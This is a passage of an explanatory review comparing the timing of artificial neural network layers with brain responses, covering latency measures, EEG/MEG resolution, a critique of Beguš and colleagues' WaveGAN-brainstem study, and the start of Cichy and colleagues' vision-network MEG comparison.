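# Comparing the timing of network layers with brain responses

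## Response latency in brains and what can stand for it in a network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, into an output through a series of learned calculations called layers. The brain also processes sights and sounds in stages, which electrical recordings show unfolding over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Several research groups have compared the two sequences by giving people and a network the same sound, image or word and checking whether the network's layers line up with the timing of the brain response. Researchers often treat a match as evidence that the network and the brain represent the input in similar ways.

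A brain area and an intermediate layer (a stage between the network's input and its output) may respond at matching times. Whether this match reveals what the layer represents depends on the definition of representation. In the stricter sense, a representation is activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses as information about that thing. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, "linearly readable information", meaning that a weighted sum of the activity is enough to recover the information. A layer can meet this definition even if nothing later in the network uses the information.

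There is also a more basic difficulty. A brain response comes with a clock attached, and most networks have no clock at all.

### Latency in a brain response

Latency is the time from a stimulus, or from a feature of it such as the moment a voice starts, to a chosen point in the response. Peak latency is the time to the response's largest value. Onset latency is the time until the response first reaches a set fraction of its peak, such as 30%. *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures* (Liesefeld, 2018) describes both, along with percent-area latency, the time by which a set share of the area under the response curve, usually half, has accumulated.

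Different latency measures can give figures about 50 ms apart for the same response. Consider a response that starts at 80 ms, rises linearly to a peak at 120 ms and falls linearly to zero at 240 ms. Its peak latency is 120 ms, its onset latency at 30% of full height is 92 ms, and its 50%-area latency is about 142 ms.

Peak latency is the easiest of these to extract and the most widely used, but Liesefeld warns that noise corrupts it easily. A search for the largest value will often find a small, fast fluctuation on top of the real response. The resulting error can be large when the peak is broad, and later responses tend to be broader, so the timing of late brain activity is usually less certain than the timing of early activity. Percent-area latency resists noise best, and onset latency falls in between. Researchers can also make the estimate more stable by averaging the responses of all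 participants but one, measuring the latency, and repeating with a different person left out each time.

These measures all work on any curve that changes over time, not just a voltage. For instance, *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) uses a measure related to onset latency, the time at which a decoding score reaches half its peak. Decoding scores measure how well a program can read a speech feature out of neural activity. Most comparisons between brains and networks likewise measure the latency of a similarity curve rather than of the brain signal itself.

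### What the recordings can resolve

Three recording methods supply most of the data. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp, magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neural currents produce outside the head, and electrocorticography (ECoG) measures voltages through electrodes on the surface of the brain, which requires surgery. *Large-scale brain networks and intra-axial tumor surgery* attributes all three signals to the summed currents at the connections between neurons in the outer layers of the cortex. Functional MRI, the other common method, is much too slow for this purpose because it tracks blood oxygen, which takes 3 to 4 seconds to peak after a burst of neural activity, according to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026).

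EEG and MEG sample every millisecond or faster, but differ more in spatial resolution. The skull conducts electricity poorly and smears the voltages that reach the scalp, so EEG blurs activity over roughly 5 to 9 cm, according to a figure cited in *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* (Burle, Spieser and colleagues, 2015). *ABOT*, a paper on software for cleaning neural recordings, gives MEG a resolution of a few millimetres and less than a millisecond, which probably describes what MEG can do under good conditions. *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* gives about 1 cm and about 5 ms for ECoG, which avoids the skull but covers only the patch of brain under the electrodes.

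Burle and colleagues argue that EEG's poor spatial resolution also distorts its timing. They simulated two sources in the brain, 6 cm apart, one peaking at 100 ms and the other at 250 ms, and calculated what scalp electrodes above them would record. Because each electrode picked up a mixture of both sources, the one over the earlier source peaked 44 ms late and the one over the later source 33 ms early, which shrank the true gap of 150 ms to 73 ms. In a second simulation, they changed only the relative strength of the sources, and the scalp peaks still moved toward the stronger source's peak. A difference in scalp latency alone could therefore reflect a difference in strength. Burle and colleagues caution that the size of the error depends on the arrangement of the sources, and their sources were long and overlapping. A transform that estimates the current flowing through the skull at each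 point recovered peaks at 103 and 246 ms, close to the true values.

Researchers use a specialized form of EEG to record the brainstem response to complex sound, or cABR. They play a short sound such as a syllable thousands of times and average the recordings until the small early response stands out from other brain activity. The response has an onset component, which follows abrupt events such as the release of a consonant, and a frequency-following component, which repeats at the frequency of the voice's pitch. *The Potential Role of the cABR in Assessment and Management* notes that the waveform closely resembles the sound that evoked it and that the response to the syllable "da" starts about 9 ms after the sound does.

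Auditory brainstem responses occur much earlier than cortical responses to pictures. After a click, the classic brainstem waves all arrive within about 10 ms. In *Comparing methods for deriving the auditory brainstem response to continuous speech*, Shan and Maddox (2025) link wave I to the auditory nerve, wave III to the cochlear nucleus, and wave V to the inferior colliculus and lateral lemniscus, which are successive stations on the way from the ear to the cortex. They used EEG sampled every 0.1 ms.

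The origin of the cABR is less settled than its name suggests. Researchers have often cited the 5 to 9 ms latency of its frequency-following component as evidence that it comes from below the cortex, because the inferior colliculus responds at 5 to 7 ms. Coffey, Nicol and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving perspectives on the sources of the frequency-following response*, find this argument hard to defend because the latency varies with the loudness and pitch of the sound, one study measured 14.6 ms, and electrodes inside the brain have picked up cortical responses as early as about 9 ms. They favour a mixture of sources, from the auditory nerve up to the cortex. A matching latency therefore does not establish which structure produced a signal, even within the brain.

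### Layers, filters and feature maps

The network quantities to compare with brain responses are activations, the numbers that a layer computes in response to an input and passes to the next layer. Many of the networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning that their layers consist of filters. A filter is a short list of learned weights that slides along the input. At each position, it multiplies the input values by its weights and adds up the results.

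A filter with the weights −1 and 1 slides along a sound stored as the four values 0, 0, 3, 1 and produces 0, 3, −2. Networks commonly replace negative results with zero, which leaves 0, 3, 0 as the filter's feature map. The map peaks where the sound suddenly gets larger, so this filter crudely detects onsets. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own feature map, and the next layer's filters slide over all of those maps together. For a photograph, the filters slide across height and width, and each feature map is a grid.

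### Signal time, layer order and recurrent steps

Papers in this field use three different things as a network's "time", often without marking the difference.

Signal time is position along the sound's time axis within a layer. Suppose a recording of the syllable "ba" has 16,000 samples per second, and a layer's filters move along it four samples at a time. Position 400 in the feature maps is then 1,600 samples into the recording, or 100 ms. The conversion depends only on the sampling rate and the filters' step size, so it requires no assumptions about brains or computers.

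Signal time identifies the part of the sound a layer responds to, but does not measure how long the layer took to respond. A convolutional network usually receives the whole recording at once, and a filter can cover samples on both sides of a position, so a layer's peak can fall before the peak in the sound that caused it. This is impossible for a neuron. An offset in signal time is measured in milliseconds, like a neural delay, but it has a different origin.

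A photograph has no time axis, so position 400 in a network's feature map corresponds to a place in the picture. The order in which the layers compute can still stand for time. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) compared an eight-layer vision network with MEG recordings in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*. They acknowledge that their network "does not model time" and rely on the strict order in which information passes from layer to layer. Layer 5 comes after layer 4, but the order doesn't specify how many milliseconds separate them. To assign times to the layers, a researcher must either assume a duration for each one or find when each layer best matches the brain. The second method is the usual one, but its times come from the brain data, so their agreement with the brain is not evidence, and the comparison can only test the order of the layers.

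A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself. While the same photograph is held at the input, the network updates its activations repeatedly, and each update is one step. This is closer to what brains do than a single feedforward pass, since the visual system has abundant feedback connections. Wardle and Baker (2020) report in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* that recurrent networks capture the changing response to an object more closely than feedforward networks do. The steps still have to be converted to milliseconds, and nothing in the network determines how. Ten steps could stand for 100 ms at 10 ms each or for 300 ms at 30 ms each. The exception is a recurrent network that takes in a new slice of sound at every step, because the length of the slice sets the duration of the step.

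The time a chip takes to calculate each layer cannot stand for response latency, because it depends on the hardware and software and has no bearing on what the layer represents. The same network produces essentially the same activations on an old laptop and on a data-centre chip that runs a hundred times faster. A layer with more multiplications takes longer whatever it responds to, and a chip may process the start and the end of a sound simultaneously.

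### Two ways to compare

Using signal time, peaks in a layer's output can be compared directly with peaks in the brain response. The researcher averages a layer's feature maps at each time point, which gives one curve per layer, much as averaging over trials gives one EEG curve. The latency of each peak is then measured relative to the sound. Beguš, Zhou and Zhao (2023) compare speech-generating networks with the complex auditory brainstem response (cABR) in this way in *Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem*. The method needs no fitted mapping between the two signals, and both latencies are in milliseconds. It only works for inputs with a time axis and for networks that keep fine timing in their layers.

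Layer order has to be compared with brain timing indirectly. For each layer, the researcher calculates how similar the layer is to the brain response at every moment after the stimulus, notes when that similarity peaks, and then correlates layer depth with these peak times. Raugel and colleagues call this layer–latency correlation a "temporal score". A value near 1 means that deeper layers match later brain activity. The score does not measure how long the delays between layers are, so three successive layers with best matches at 100, 110 and 120 ms score exactly 1, as do three with best matches at 100, 300 and 500 ms.

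The indirect comparison depends on how researchers measure similarity between a layer with thousands of units and a brain recording with a few hundred sensors. No unit corresponds to any particular sensor, and researchers have two main ways of dealing with this.

#### Dissimilarity matrices

A dissimilarity matrix is a table of how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli. Researchers can compare a network's matrix with a brain's to test whether stimuli that evoke similar responses in the network also do so in the brain, without having to match individual units to sensors.

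In this example with invented numbers, the stimuli are photographs of a dog, a cat and a car. Two units in an early layer respond to them with (2, 1), (6, 3) and (3, 1). The dissimilarity of two pictures is the difference between each unit's responses to them, summed over the units. Dog and cat differ by 4 on the first unit and 2 on the second, so their dissimilarity is 6. In a late layer the responses are (5, 1), (4, 1) and (0, 6), so the dissimilarity of dog and cat is only 1. For the brain, dissimilarity is how often a program can tell from the MEG signal which of the two pictures a person was viewing, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

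| Pair | Early layer | Late layer | Brain, 100 ms | Brain, 150 ms | Brain, 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 6 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Dog–car | 1 | 10 | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Cat–car | 5 | 9 | 70% | 70% | 85% |

The columns have different units, so researchers often compare them by rank. Spearman's correlation is 1 when the pairs have the same order in both columns and −1 when the order is reversed. At the three times, the early layer's correlations with the brain are 1, 0.5 and −1, and the late layer's are −1, −0.5 and 1. The early layer therefore matches the brain best at 100 ms and the late layer at 200 ms, so the layers follow the order of the brain response.

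Three pairs of images are too few to be useful evidence that a layer matches a brain response, because a random ordering of their differences would match perfectly one time in six. Cichy and colleagues used 118 images, which make 6,903 pairs, and built a matrix of the differences between images for each network layer and each millisecond of MEG. They measured these differences by classifier accuracy for the brain, and by 1 minus the rank correlation between two images' activations for the network.

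#### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a brain signal from a layer's activations. In the earlier example, the first unit of the early layer has responses of 2 to the dog, 6 to the cat and 3 to the car. Suppose one MEG sensor reads 1.0, 3.0 and 1.4 for the same pictures at 100 ms. Fitting a single weight to the dog and the cat alone gives 0.5, so the model predicts 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the car, compared with the measured 1.4. Holding out each picture in turn gives predictions of about 1.0, 2.9 and 1.5, which correlate with the measurements at above 0.99.

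At 200 ms the sensor reads 2, 2 and −1. The same procedure predicts 1.2 for the car, which is badly wrong, and the correlation across the three held-out pictures is close to −1. This unit helps predict the brain's response at 100 ms but not at 200 ms.

Real layers have far more units than there are pictures to fit them to, so an unrestrained regression would fit noise. Raugel and colleagues use ridge regression, which chooses the weights *W* that minimise

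‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

where *X* holds the layer's activations and *Y* the brain signals. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. In the example, setting λ to 10 would shrink the weight from 0.5 to 0.4. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured signals on held-out images.

The two methods can give different results for the same layer. A dissimilarity matrix usually counts every unit equally, while an encoding model can give large weights to a few useful units and very small weights to the rest. If only a small part of a layer's activity resembles the brain's, an encoding model may detect the resemblance when the matrix does not, and this may shift the time of best match.

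Continuous speech has no single moment at which the stimulus appears, so *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* uses a single delay, τ. The model predicts the brain signal at time *t* from the network's response to the sound at time *t* − τ. Refitting the model at a range of delays produces a similarity curve, and the delay with the best prediction serves as the latency.

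The sampling rate limits how precisely that latency can be measured. In this ECoG work, the network features and the brain signal are both sampled 20 times a second, so candidate delays are 50 ms apart. Raugel and colleagues reduced their MEG data to 30 samples a second, about one every 33 ms, and took a layer's latency as the middle of the period in which its score stays within 5% of its maximum. Sampling every 33 ms is enough to separate early from late responses to a picture, but it is too coarse for the brainstem, where the whole sequence of waves evoked by a click ends within 10 ms.

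## Speech-generating networks compared with the brainstem, in milliseconds

Beguš and colleagues compared network and brain latencies directly. They tried to reproduce an earlier experiment's finding that the brainstem response to a certain syllable peaked about a millisecond later in Spanish speakers than in English speakers. They trained networks on English or Spanish recordings and concluded that peaks in an intermediate layer also came later in the Spanish-trained networks, by a similar amount. However, the time differences are very small, and their direction depends on how the researchers prepare the waveforms.

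### The brain response to one syllable

The consonants "b" and "p" both start with closed lips. When the lips open, they release a short burst of noise, and the vocal cords start to vibrate at about the same time or slightly later. The delay from the burst to the vibration is the voice onset time, and listeners use it to tell the two consonants apart. The delay that separates "b" from "p" differs between languages, so the same syllable can sound like "ba" to a speaker of one language and "pa" to a speaker of another.

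Zhao and Kuhl (2018), in *Linguistic effect on speech perception observed at the brainstem*, synthesised seven syllables with voice onset times from −30 to +30 ms, where a negative value means voicing starts before the burst. They asked 29 English speakers and 20 Spanish speakers to label each one "ba" or "pa". The two groups differed most in how they labelled the syllable at +10 ms, so Zhao and Kuhl used it for the brain recordings. Among the people they recorded, Spanish speakers labelled it "pa" 85% of the time and English speakers 35%.

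Zhao and Kuhl recorded only people who clearly relied on voice onset time and whose boundary was on the expected side of 10 ms, which left 14 English and 15 Spanish speakers in the final analysis. This selection made a group difference easier to detect. They caution that the result may not extend to people who rely on other cues, such as the puff of air after an English "p". The Spanish speakers also spoke English well, although Beguš and colleagues later describe both groups as monolingual.

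The syllable consisted of a 2 ms burst, 10 ms of silence and an "ah" vowel whose pitch fell from 95 to 90 Hz. The vowel's waveform repeated about every 11 ms, which is one period. Participants heard the syllable 6,000 times while they watched silent videos, and the EEG system took a sample every 0.2 ms. The averaged response had two early peaks. The first came 5 to 15 ms after the start of the sound and followed the burst. The second came at 25 to 35 ms and followed the start of the voice.

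The first peak had the same latency in both groups. The second came at 29.69 ms on average in English speakers and 30.60 ms in Spanish speakers, a difference of 0.91 ms, or four to five EEG samples. The later peak in Spanish speakers makes sense, because they mostly heard a "p", which has later voicing than a "b". When Beguš and colleagues reanalysed the whole response curve with a more flexible regression, they found a significant difference between the groups in a 4 ms window around the second peak, but not in every window they analysed.

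Zhao and Kuhl also found that people with a later second peak were more likely to label the syllable "pa". Latency accounted for about a third of the variation in labelling. Some of this correlation probably arose because they pooled two groups that they had selected for hearing the syllable differently. A latency difference between the groups would produce a correlation in the pool even if latency and perception were unrelated within each group.

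The response may not come entirely from the brainstem. Zhao and Kuhl recorded MEG at the same time and estimated that both peaks came from sources deep in the head, using a simple sphere in place of each person's brain scan. They regard the peaks as mainly subcortical but say the auditory cortex may contribute after thousands of repetitions. The second peak comes about 11 ms after the first peak of the voice in the sound, which is late enough for the earliest cortical responses that Coffey, Nicol and colleagues describe. Beguš and colleagues also acknowledge possible cortical sources. A cortical contribution would weaken the claim that the networks match the brainstem in particular, but it would not affect the comparison of latencies.

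Later evidence from the cortex gives some reason for caution about how deeply language experience changes consonant processing. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* (2025) reports recordings from people who listened to their own language and an unfamiliar one. A speech area in the temporal lobe responded to vowels and consonants similarly in both languages, but it encoded word boundaries, word frequency and typical sound sequences more strongly in the native language. This does not contradict Zhao and Kuhl, who measured an earlier response to a single borderline consonant. A shift of under a millisecond could also easily go unnoticed in natural speech.

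### Two networks trained against each other

Beguš and colleagues used WaveGAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a sound of 16,384 samples. The discriminator takes in either a real recording or a generated sound and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real and generated sounds differently, and the generator to produce sounds that score more like real ones. The generator never takes in a recording and improves only through the discriminator's scores. Neither network receives labels that identify the consonants.

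Beguš and colleagues treat the generator as a model of speaking and the discriminator as a model of listening. The people in the EEG experiment were listening, so the discriminator is the closer counterpart.

Each network has five convolutional layers. In the discriminator, the number of positions along the time axis falls from 16,384 in the sound to 4,096 in the first layer and then to 1,024, 256, 64 and 16. The generator works in the opposite direction. Its filters spread each value in a coarse layer over several positions in a finer one, until the fifth layer outputs the sound. Beguš and colleagues measured the layer next to the sound in each network, the discriminator's first and the generator's fourth. Both have 64 feature maps with 4,096 positions each.

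The training sounds were the first syllables of words that begin with "p", "t", "k", "b", "d" or "g". TIMIT, a corpus of American English, supplied 9,921 of them, and DIMEx100, a corpus of Mexican Spanish, supplied 20,359. Beguš and colleagues trained two generator–discriminator pairs on each language, for about 40,000 steps each. They chose this length because the first Spanish pair began to show mode collapse at that point, meaning that its generator produced only a few kinds of output.

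### From 64 feature maps to one curve

This formula averages a layer's feature maps into a single curve:

*t* = (1/*n*) Σ *Cᵢ*

where *Cᵢ* is the *i*-th feature map and *n* is 64. Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Interpreting Intermediate Convolutional Layers of Generative CNNs Trained on Waveforms*, developed this technique for speech generators. They used the averaged curves to examine how each layer encodes vowels, the noise of sounds such as "s", and the silence before a consonant's release. They also changed individual input numbers and followed the effects through the layers to the sound.

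Beguš and colleagues expect the two signals to look alike because an EEG electrode also picks up the summed activity of many cells.

Beguš and Zhou state that 16,384 samples make 1.024 seconds of sound, which is 16,000 samples per second. A 4,096-position layer has one position for every four samples, so neighbouring positions are 0.25 ms apart. The 2023 networks have the same dimensions, so the same conversion should apply. Beguš and colleagues report differences of 0.5 to 1.3 ms, or about two to five positions, between the Spanish-trained and English-trained networks.

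Peaks can also fall between positions. The researchers stretched the layer's curve to the length of the sound and fitted a parabola through the highest value and its neighbours. For example, if three neighbouring values are 3, 5 and 4, the parabola peaks one-sixth of a step after the middle value. The networks' time resolution is therefore fine enough to detect a difference of 0.5 ms.

The source of such a small difference is harder to determine. Each filter is 25 samples long, or about 1.6 ms of sound, so the difference is shorter than one filter. The peak of the averaged feature maps can also move without any map changing its timing. Suppose one map has the values 5, 3, 0 at three positions and another has 0, 1, 4. Their average is 2.5, 2, 2, which peaks at the first position. If the second map becomes twice as strong, the average is 2.5, 2.5, 4, and the peak moves to the third position,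 0.5 ms later. The scalp peaks in the EEG simulations by Burle, Spieser and colleagues moved for the same reason.

### Making the generator reproduce the syllable

The discriminator can take in the syllable from the EEG experiment directly, but the generator only takes in 100 numbers. Beguš and colleagues therefore searched for numbers that make the generator's output as close as possible to the syllable. They minimised

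‖*S*(*s*) − *S*(*G*(*z*))‖₁

where *s* is the syllable, *z* the 100 numbers, *G*(*z*) the resulting sound, and *S* a function that turns a sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two spectrograms. The search starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, 10,000 times.

The researchers produced 20 sounds with each of the four generators and discarded six from the English generators because they could not make out any voice periods in them. This left 74 sounds, 34 English and 40 Spanish. The Spanish generator produced nonsense unless there was silence before the syllable, so the researchers added 1,000 samples of silence there for both languages.

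The 74 sounds only approximate the syllable. A spectrogram normally leaves out the exact alignment of the waves that make up a sound, so two sounds with nearly the same spectrogram can have their tallest peaks at different moments. The English and Spanish generators therefore did not produce identical waveforms, so Beguš and colleagues measured the timing of each layer's peak relative to the peak in the corresponding sound.

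Their formula for peak latency is

Δ*tₙ* = *tₙ*(sound) − *tₙ*(layer)

where *n* is the number of the voice period and the burst counts as period 0. If the sound peaks at 80.0 ms and the layer at 80.5 ms, Δ*t* is −0.5 ms, so a more negative value means a later layer peak. They took absolute values of the waveform first, which turns every trough into a crest. The layer's curve consists of activations after negative values have been set to zero, or reduced in the discriminator's case, and it can respond to troughs as well as crests.

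In the generator, the fourth layer computes its values before the fifth layer turns them into sound, so this latency cannot be a response time. A "later" peak in the fourth layer is further along the recording's time axis than the sound's peak, even though the network calculated it earlier.

### The three latency tests

Beguš and colleagues ran one test on the generators and two on the discriminators. The table shows how many milliseconds later the Spanish-trained networks peaked than the English-trained ones. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

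| Part of the syllable | Generator | Discriminator, real syllable | Discriminator, generated sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 0.1 | – | 0.0 |
| Period 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Period 2 | 0.7 | later | −0.3 |
| Period 3 | 0.4 | – | 0.6* |
| Period 4 | 1.0* | later | 0.0 |
| Period 5 | 1.3* | – | 0.1 |
| Period 6 | −0.5 | later | −0.8* |
| Period 7 | 0.9 | later | −0.1 |

In the generators, periods 2, 4, 5 and 7 differed significantly before the correction, all in the same direction as the brain response. Only periods 4 and 5 remained significant after it. Period 2 just missed significance, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.0501. None of the differences in periods 8 to 11 was significant.

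The discriminators' response to the real syllable is the closest parallel to the EEG experiment, because people and networks received the same sound. There were two networks for each language, and the Spanish-trained pair peaked 0.5 ms later on average in period 1. They also peaked later in periods 2, 4, 6 and 7, but Beguš and colleagues do not report by how much. Each of the four networks produced only one curve, and Beguš and colleagues did not run a significance test.

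To get enough data for a test, the researchers gave the discriminators the 74 generated sounds. After correction, period 3 was the only period that differed significantly in the same direction as the brain, and period 6 differed significantly in the opposite direction. These results disagree with those for the real syllable, where the Spanish-trained networks peaked later, as in the brain, at period 6 but not at period 3.

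The regression for the test with generated sounds has the same number of degrees of freedom as the one for the generators, which suggests that each discriminator received only sounds from generators trained on the same language. If so, the English-trained and Spanish-trained discriminators received different sounds, and a timing difference could reflect the sounds rather than what the discriminators had learned.

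In the brain, the difference occurred in the response to the start of the voice, which corresponds to period 1. None of the network tests showed a significant difference in that period. Beguš and colleagues suggest that noise affects the networks' first period more because the signal is weaker there. That is plausible, but the start of the voice separates "b" from "p", whereas the fourth and fifth periods are well into the vowel. The researchers accept that the two differences may have separate causes, with voice onset time explaining the one in the brain and a more general difference in how the networks encode vowels explaining the one in the layers.

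They also point out that the difference is similar in size, at 0.9 ms in the brain and 0.5 to 1.3 ms in the networks. This is weaker evidence than it appears. The standard error in the generator test is about 0.3 ms, so a difference has to reach nearly 0.6 ms to be significant. Any significant difference in this test would be at least that large, and would therefore look comparable to 0.9 ms whatever had caused it.

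### How closely the curves match

Beguš and colleagues argue that, apart from the language difference, the brain response and the discriminator's first layer look almost the same when both receive the real syllable. From the burst to 130 ms, the correlation between the two curves is 0.74 for English and 0.77 for Spanish. Over two periods between 80 and 100 ms, it is 0.90 and 0.82.

To get these figures, they aligned the two curves at the peak of the burst, multiplied the layer's values by 33.3 or 50, shifted them so that silence was at zero, and resampled them to match the EEG. They then applied dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of the two curves to bring similar values together. Multiplying and shifting the values cannot change a correlation directly, but it can change how the warping matches the curves.

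Warping can greatly raise a correlation. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 each have a single peak, one step apart, and their correlation is −0.33. Warping repeats some of the zeros so that both become 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the correlation rises to 1. The figures of 0.74 and 0.77 are therefore some evidence about the shape of the curves but very little about their timing, because the procedure removes timing differences before it measures similarity. The claim that the signals match without any transformation can apply only to the unwarped curves, which Beguš and colleagues compare by eye.

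Even the similarity in shape may arise simply because the brainstem response and the network layers both follow the same sound. The brainstem response closely resembles the sound that evokes it, and Beguš and colleagues observe that the layers they measured closely follow the sound's amplitude. A useful baseline would be the correlation between the brain response and a lightly processed copy of the syllable, with no network involved. If the copy matched the brain response as well as the layer did, the layer's match would show only that both systems preserve the rhythm of the voice. The article's main text does not report such a baseline.

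Beguš and colleagues reply that the curves are too similar for the general match to be an artefact, and that this makes a match in finer details, such as peak latency, more believable. The first claim is reasonable, since both signals contain the burst and the voice periods. The second does not follow, because two curves can both rise and fall every 11 ms and still differ by a millisecond for unrelated reasons.

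### The direction depends on the absolute values

In the first preprint of this work, from January 2022, Beguš and colleagues did not take absolute values of the waveforms, and their result was the reverse of the later one. The Spanish-trained networks peaked earlier than the English-trained ones, by 0.8 to 1.7 ms in the three generator periods that remained significant after correction and by 0.7 to 2.0 ms in six discriminator periods. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that this is the opposite of the brain result.

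The choice can matter this much because a vowel's waveform has several crests and troughs within each period. In a period with the values 0, 0.8, 0, −1, 0, for example, the highest value is the second and the largest absolute value is the fourth. The main resonance of an "ah" vowel is usually around 700 to 800 Hz, so a crest and the next trough are about 0.6 to 0.7 ms apart. Measuring from one instead of the other can shift a latency by about as much as the language difference.

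Beguš and colleagues give two reasons for using absolute values in the 2023 article. The generator's layer has no negative values, so a fair comparison should treat the sound's crests and troughs alike. Absolute values also reduce the effect of recording conditions. For instance, some equipment turns the waveform upside down, which swaps the crests and troughs without any audible change.

The EEG procedure partly supports Beguš and colleagues' choice. Zhao and Kuhl played half of the syllables with the waveform inverted, and averaging the responses to both versions cancels the part that depends on the waveform's sign. However, giving the discriminator both versions and averaging its curves would have copied this step more exactly. The argument about negative values is also weaker for the discriminator, because its layers shrink negative values without removing them.

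The article openly reports the reversal and argues that the timing difference is robust because it is significant under both methods. This is good evidence that the networks in the two groups differ in timing, but not that they differ in the same direction as the brain, which is the more interesting claim. The direction changes with a processing choice, and the version that agrees with the brain came after the one that did not.

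### Two trainings per language

The regressions can detect small differences because the 74 sounds provide more than 500 individual peaks. But these peaks come from four generators, two for each language. Sounds from the same generator share its learned filters, so they are not independent evidence about the effect of a language. More sounds from one network would reveal more about that network but almost nothing about what another network would learn from the same recordings.

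With four networks, even a perfect split by training language is weak evidence that language affects peak timing. If language had no effect, both Spanish-trained networks would still peak later than both English-trained ones one time in six.

Beguš and colleagues reply that the direction is consistent across both trainings, except in the discriminator's sixth period. This is truer of the pooled significant results than of the individual networks. In period 1, where the effect appears in the brain, the Spanish-trained network in the second pair of generators peaked 1.2 ms later. The average over both pairs is only 0.4 ms, which implies that the first pair differed slightly in the opposite direction.

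The preprint reports each pair of networks separately. In period 4 of the discriminator, the difference between the languages was 3.2 ms in the first pair and 0.6 ms in the second. These figures come from the analysis without absolute values, so they do not apply exactly to the published results. They still show that training new networks on the same recordings can change the measured difference by more than twice the 0.9 ms found in the brain.

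Some of this variation has nothing to do with language. If every feature map in the generator's fourth layer moved one position later and the weights in the final filters moved four samples earlier, the generator would produce nearly the same sound, but its measured latency would change by 0.25 ms. Training would do little to favor either arrangement. But a uniform shift of the whole layer would also move the burst, whose timing does not differ significantly between the languages. This is evidence against a uniform shift, though separate shifts in the filters that respond mainly to vowels remain possible.

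More training runs on each language would show how much latency varies by chance. Tests of untrained networks, which have the same structure but have learned nothing about speech, would help show whether the correlations depend on learning. The main text of the 2023 article reports no such test. In the preprint, Beguš and colleagues criticise other comparisons because correlations with the brain can arise even in untrained networks. The same concern applies to their own correlations of 0.74 and 0.77.

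### One corpus per language

All of the English syllables came from one corpus and all of the Spanish syllables from another, so any difference between the corpora could be mistaken for a difference between the languages. The Spanish set is about twice as large and comes from 100 speakers, compared with 630 for the English corpus. The mix of consonants also differs. The Spanish set has 3,015 syllables that start with "p" and 1,477 that start with "b", whereas the English set has 1,018 and 1,789.

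Beguš and colleagues kept these proportions because people also learn from the uneven mix of sounds in their language. They note that about half of the syllables in each set start with "b", "d" or "g", so neither network was trained on an unusual share of voiced consonants overall. This answers the concern about consonants fairly well, but it does not address microphones, rooms or background noise, which are not part of the language. Taking absolute values removes some effects of the equipment from the measured waveform, but the networks still learned their filters from the original recordings. Training further networks on a second corpus of each language would separate the effects of language from those of recording conditions.

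### A layer next to the sound

The measured layers are one step away from the waveform. Beguš and colleagues regard this as a strength because they expect early layers to correspond to early stages of hearing, such as the brainstem. They also report that layers further from the sound do not preserve all of the same acoustic properties, which include pitch, the burst and the lower resonances of the vowel.

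The latency tests left little choice of layer. Positions are 1 ms apart in the layer one step deeper than the one next to the sound, and 4 and 16 ms apart in the two after that. A difference of 0.9 ms is smaller than the spacing in any of these deeper layers, and the 16 ms spacing is too coarse even to separate neighbouring voice periods. The tests therefore cannot show that the layer next to the sound matches the brainstem better than a deeper layer would.

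Encoding models provide evidence for that kind of correspondence. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, published in 2023, reports that the order of layers in speech networks correlates with the path from the auditory nerve through the midbrain to the cortex. The networks also predicted neural responses to natural speech better than hand-designed speech features did. The study tested how well layers predict neural activity, not whether Spanish-trained networks peak later than English-trained ones, so it supports a general link between early layers and early stages of hearing but does not replicate the latency result.

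## Matching the layer order of vision networks to the timing of visual responses

Researchers who study vision networks test whether deeper layers match later brain activity. They cannot measure peaks in milliseconds in both the network and the brain, as Beguš and colleagues did with speech, because a photograph has no time axis. In 2016, Cichy and colleagues found a modest positive correlation between layer depth and the timing of brain activity in a network trained to recognise objects. Most later tests of layer order have also found a positive correlation in newer networks. Its size varies widely, partly because researchers calculate it in different ways.

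### From 118 photographs to eight peak times

Cichy and colleagues showed 15 people 118 photographs of everyday objects, each from a different category. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and every participant saw it 30 times during the MEG recording. The participants only had to press a button when a paper clip appeared, so they paid attention without having to name or sort the objects.

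The network had the same design as AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The researchers trained it on about 900,000 photographs from 683 categories and kept the 118 test photographs out of the training set. For 111 of the test photographs, the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

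Single MEG recordings are noisy, so the researchers randomly divided the 30 recordings of each photograph into groups of five and averaged each group, which left six cleaner patterns per photograph. For each pair of photographs, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart using five patterns from each, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this 100 times with new groups. The average accuracy became the pair's entry in the brain's dissimilarity matrix for that millisecond. The recordings ran from 100 ms before the photograph appeared to 1,000 ms after, so the 6,903 pairs produced about 7.6 million entries per person.

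One matrix is enough for each layer because the layer's activations don't change while the photograph stays the same. Comparing each layer's matrix with the brain's matrix at every millisecond gave eight similarity curves per person, one for each layer, and a peak latency for each curve.

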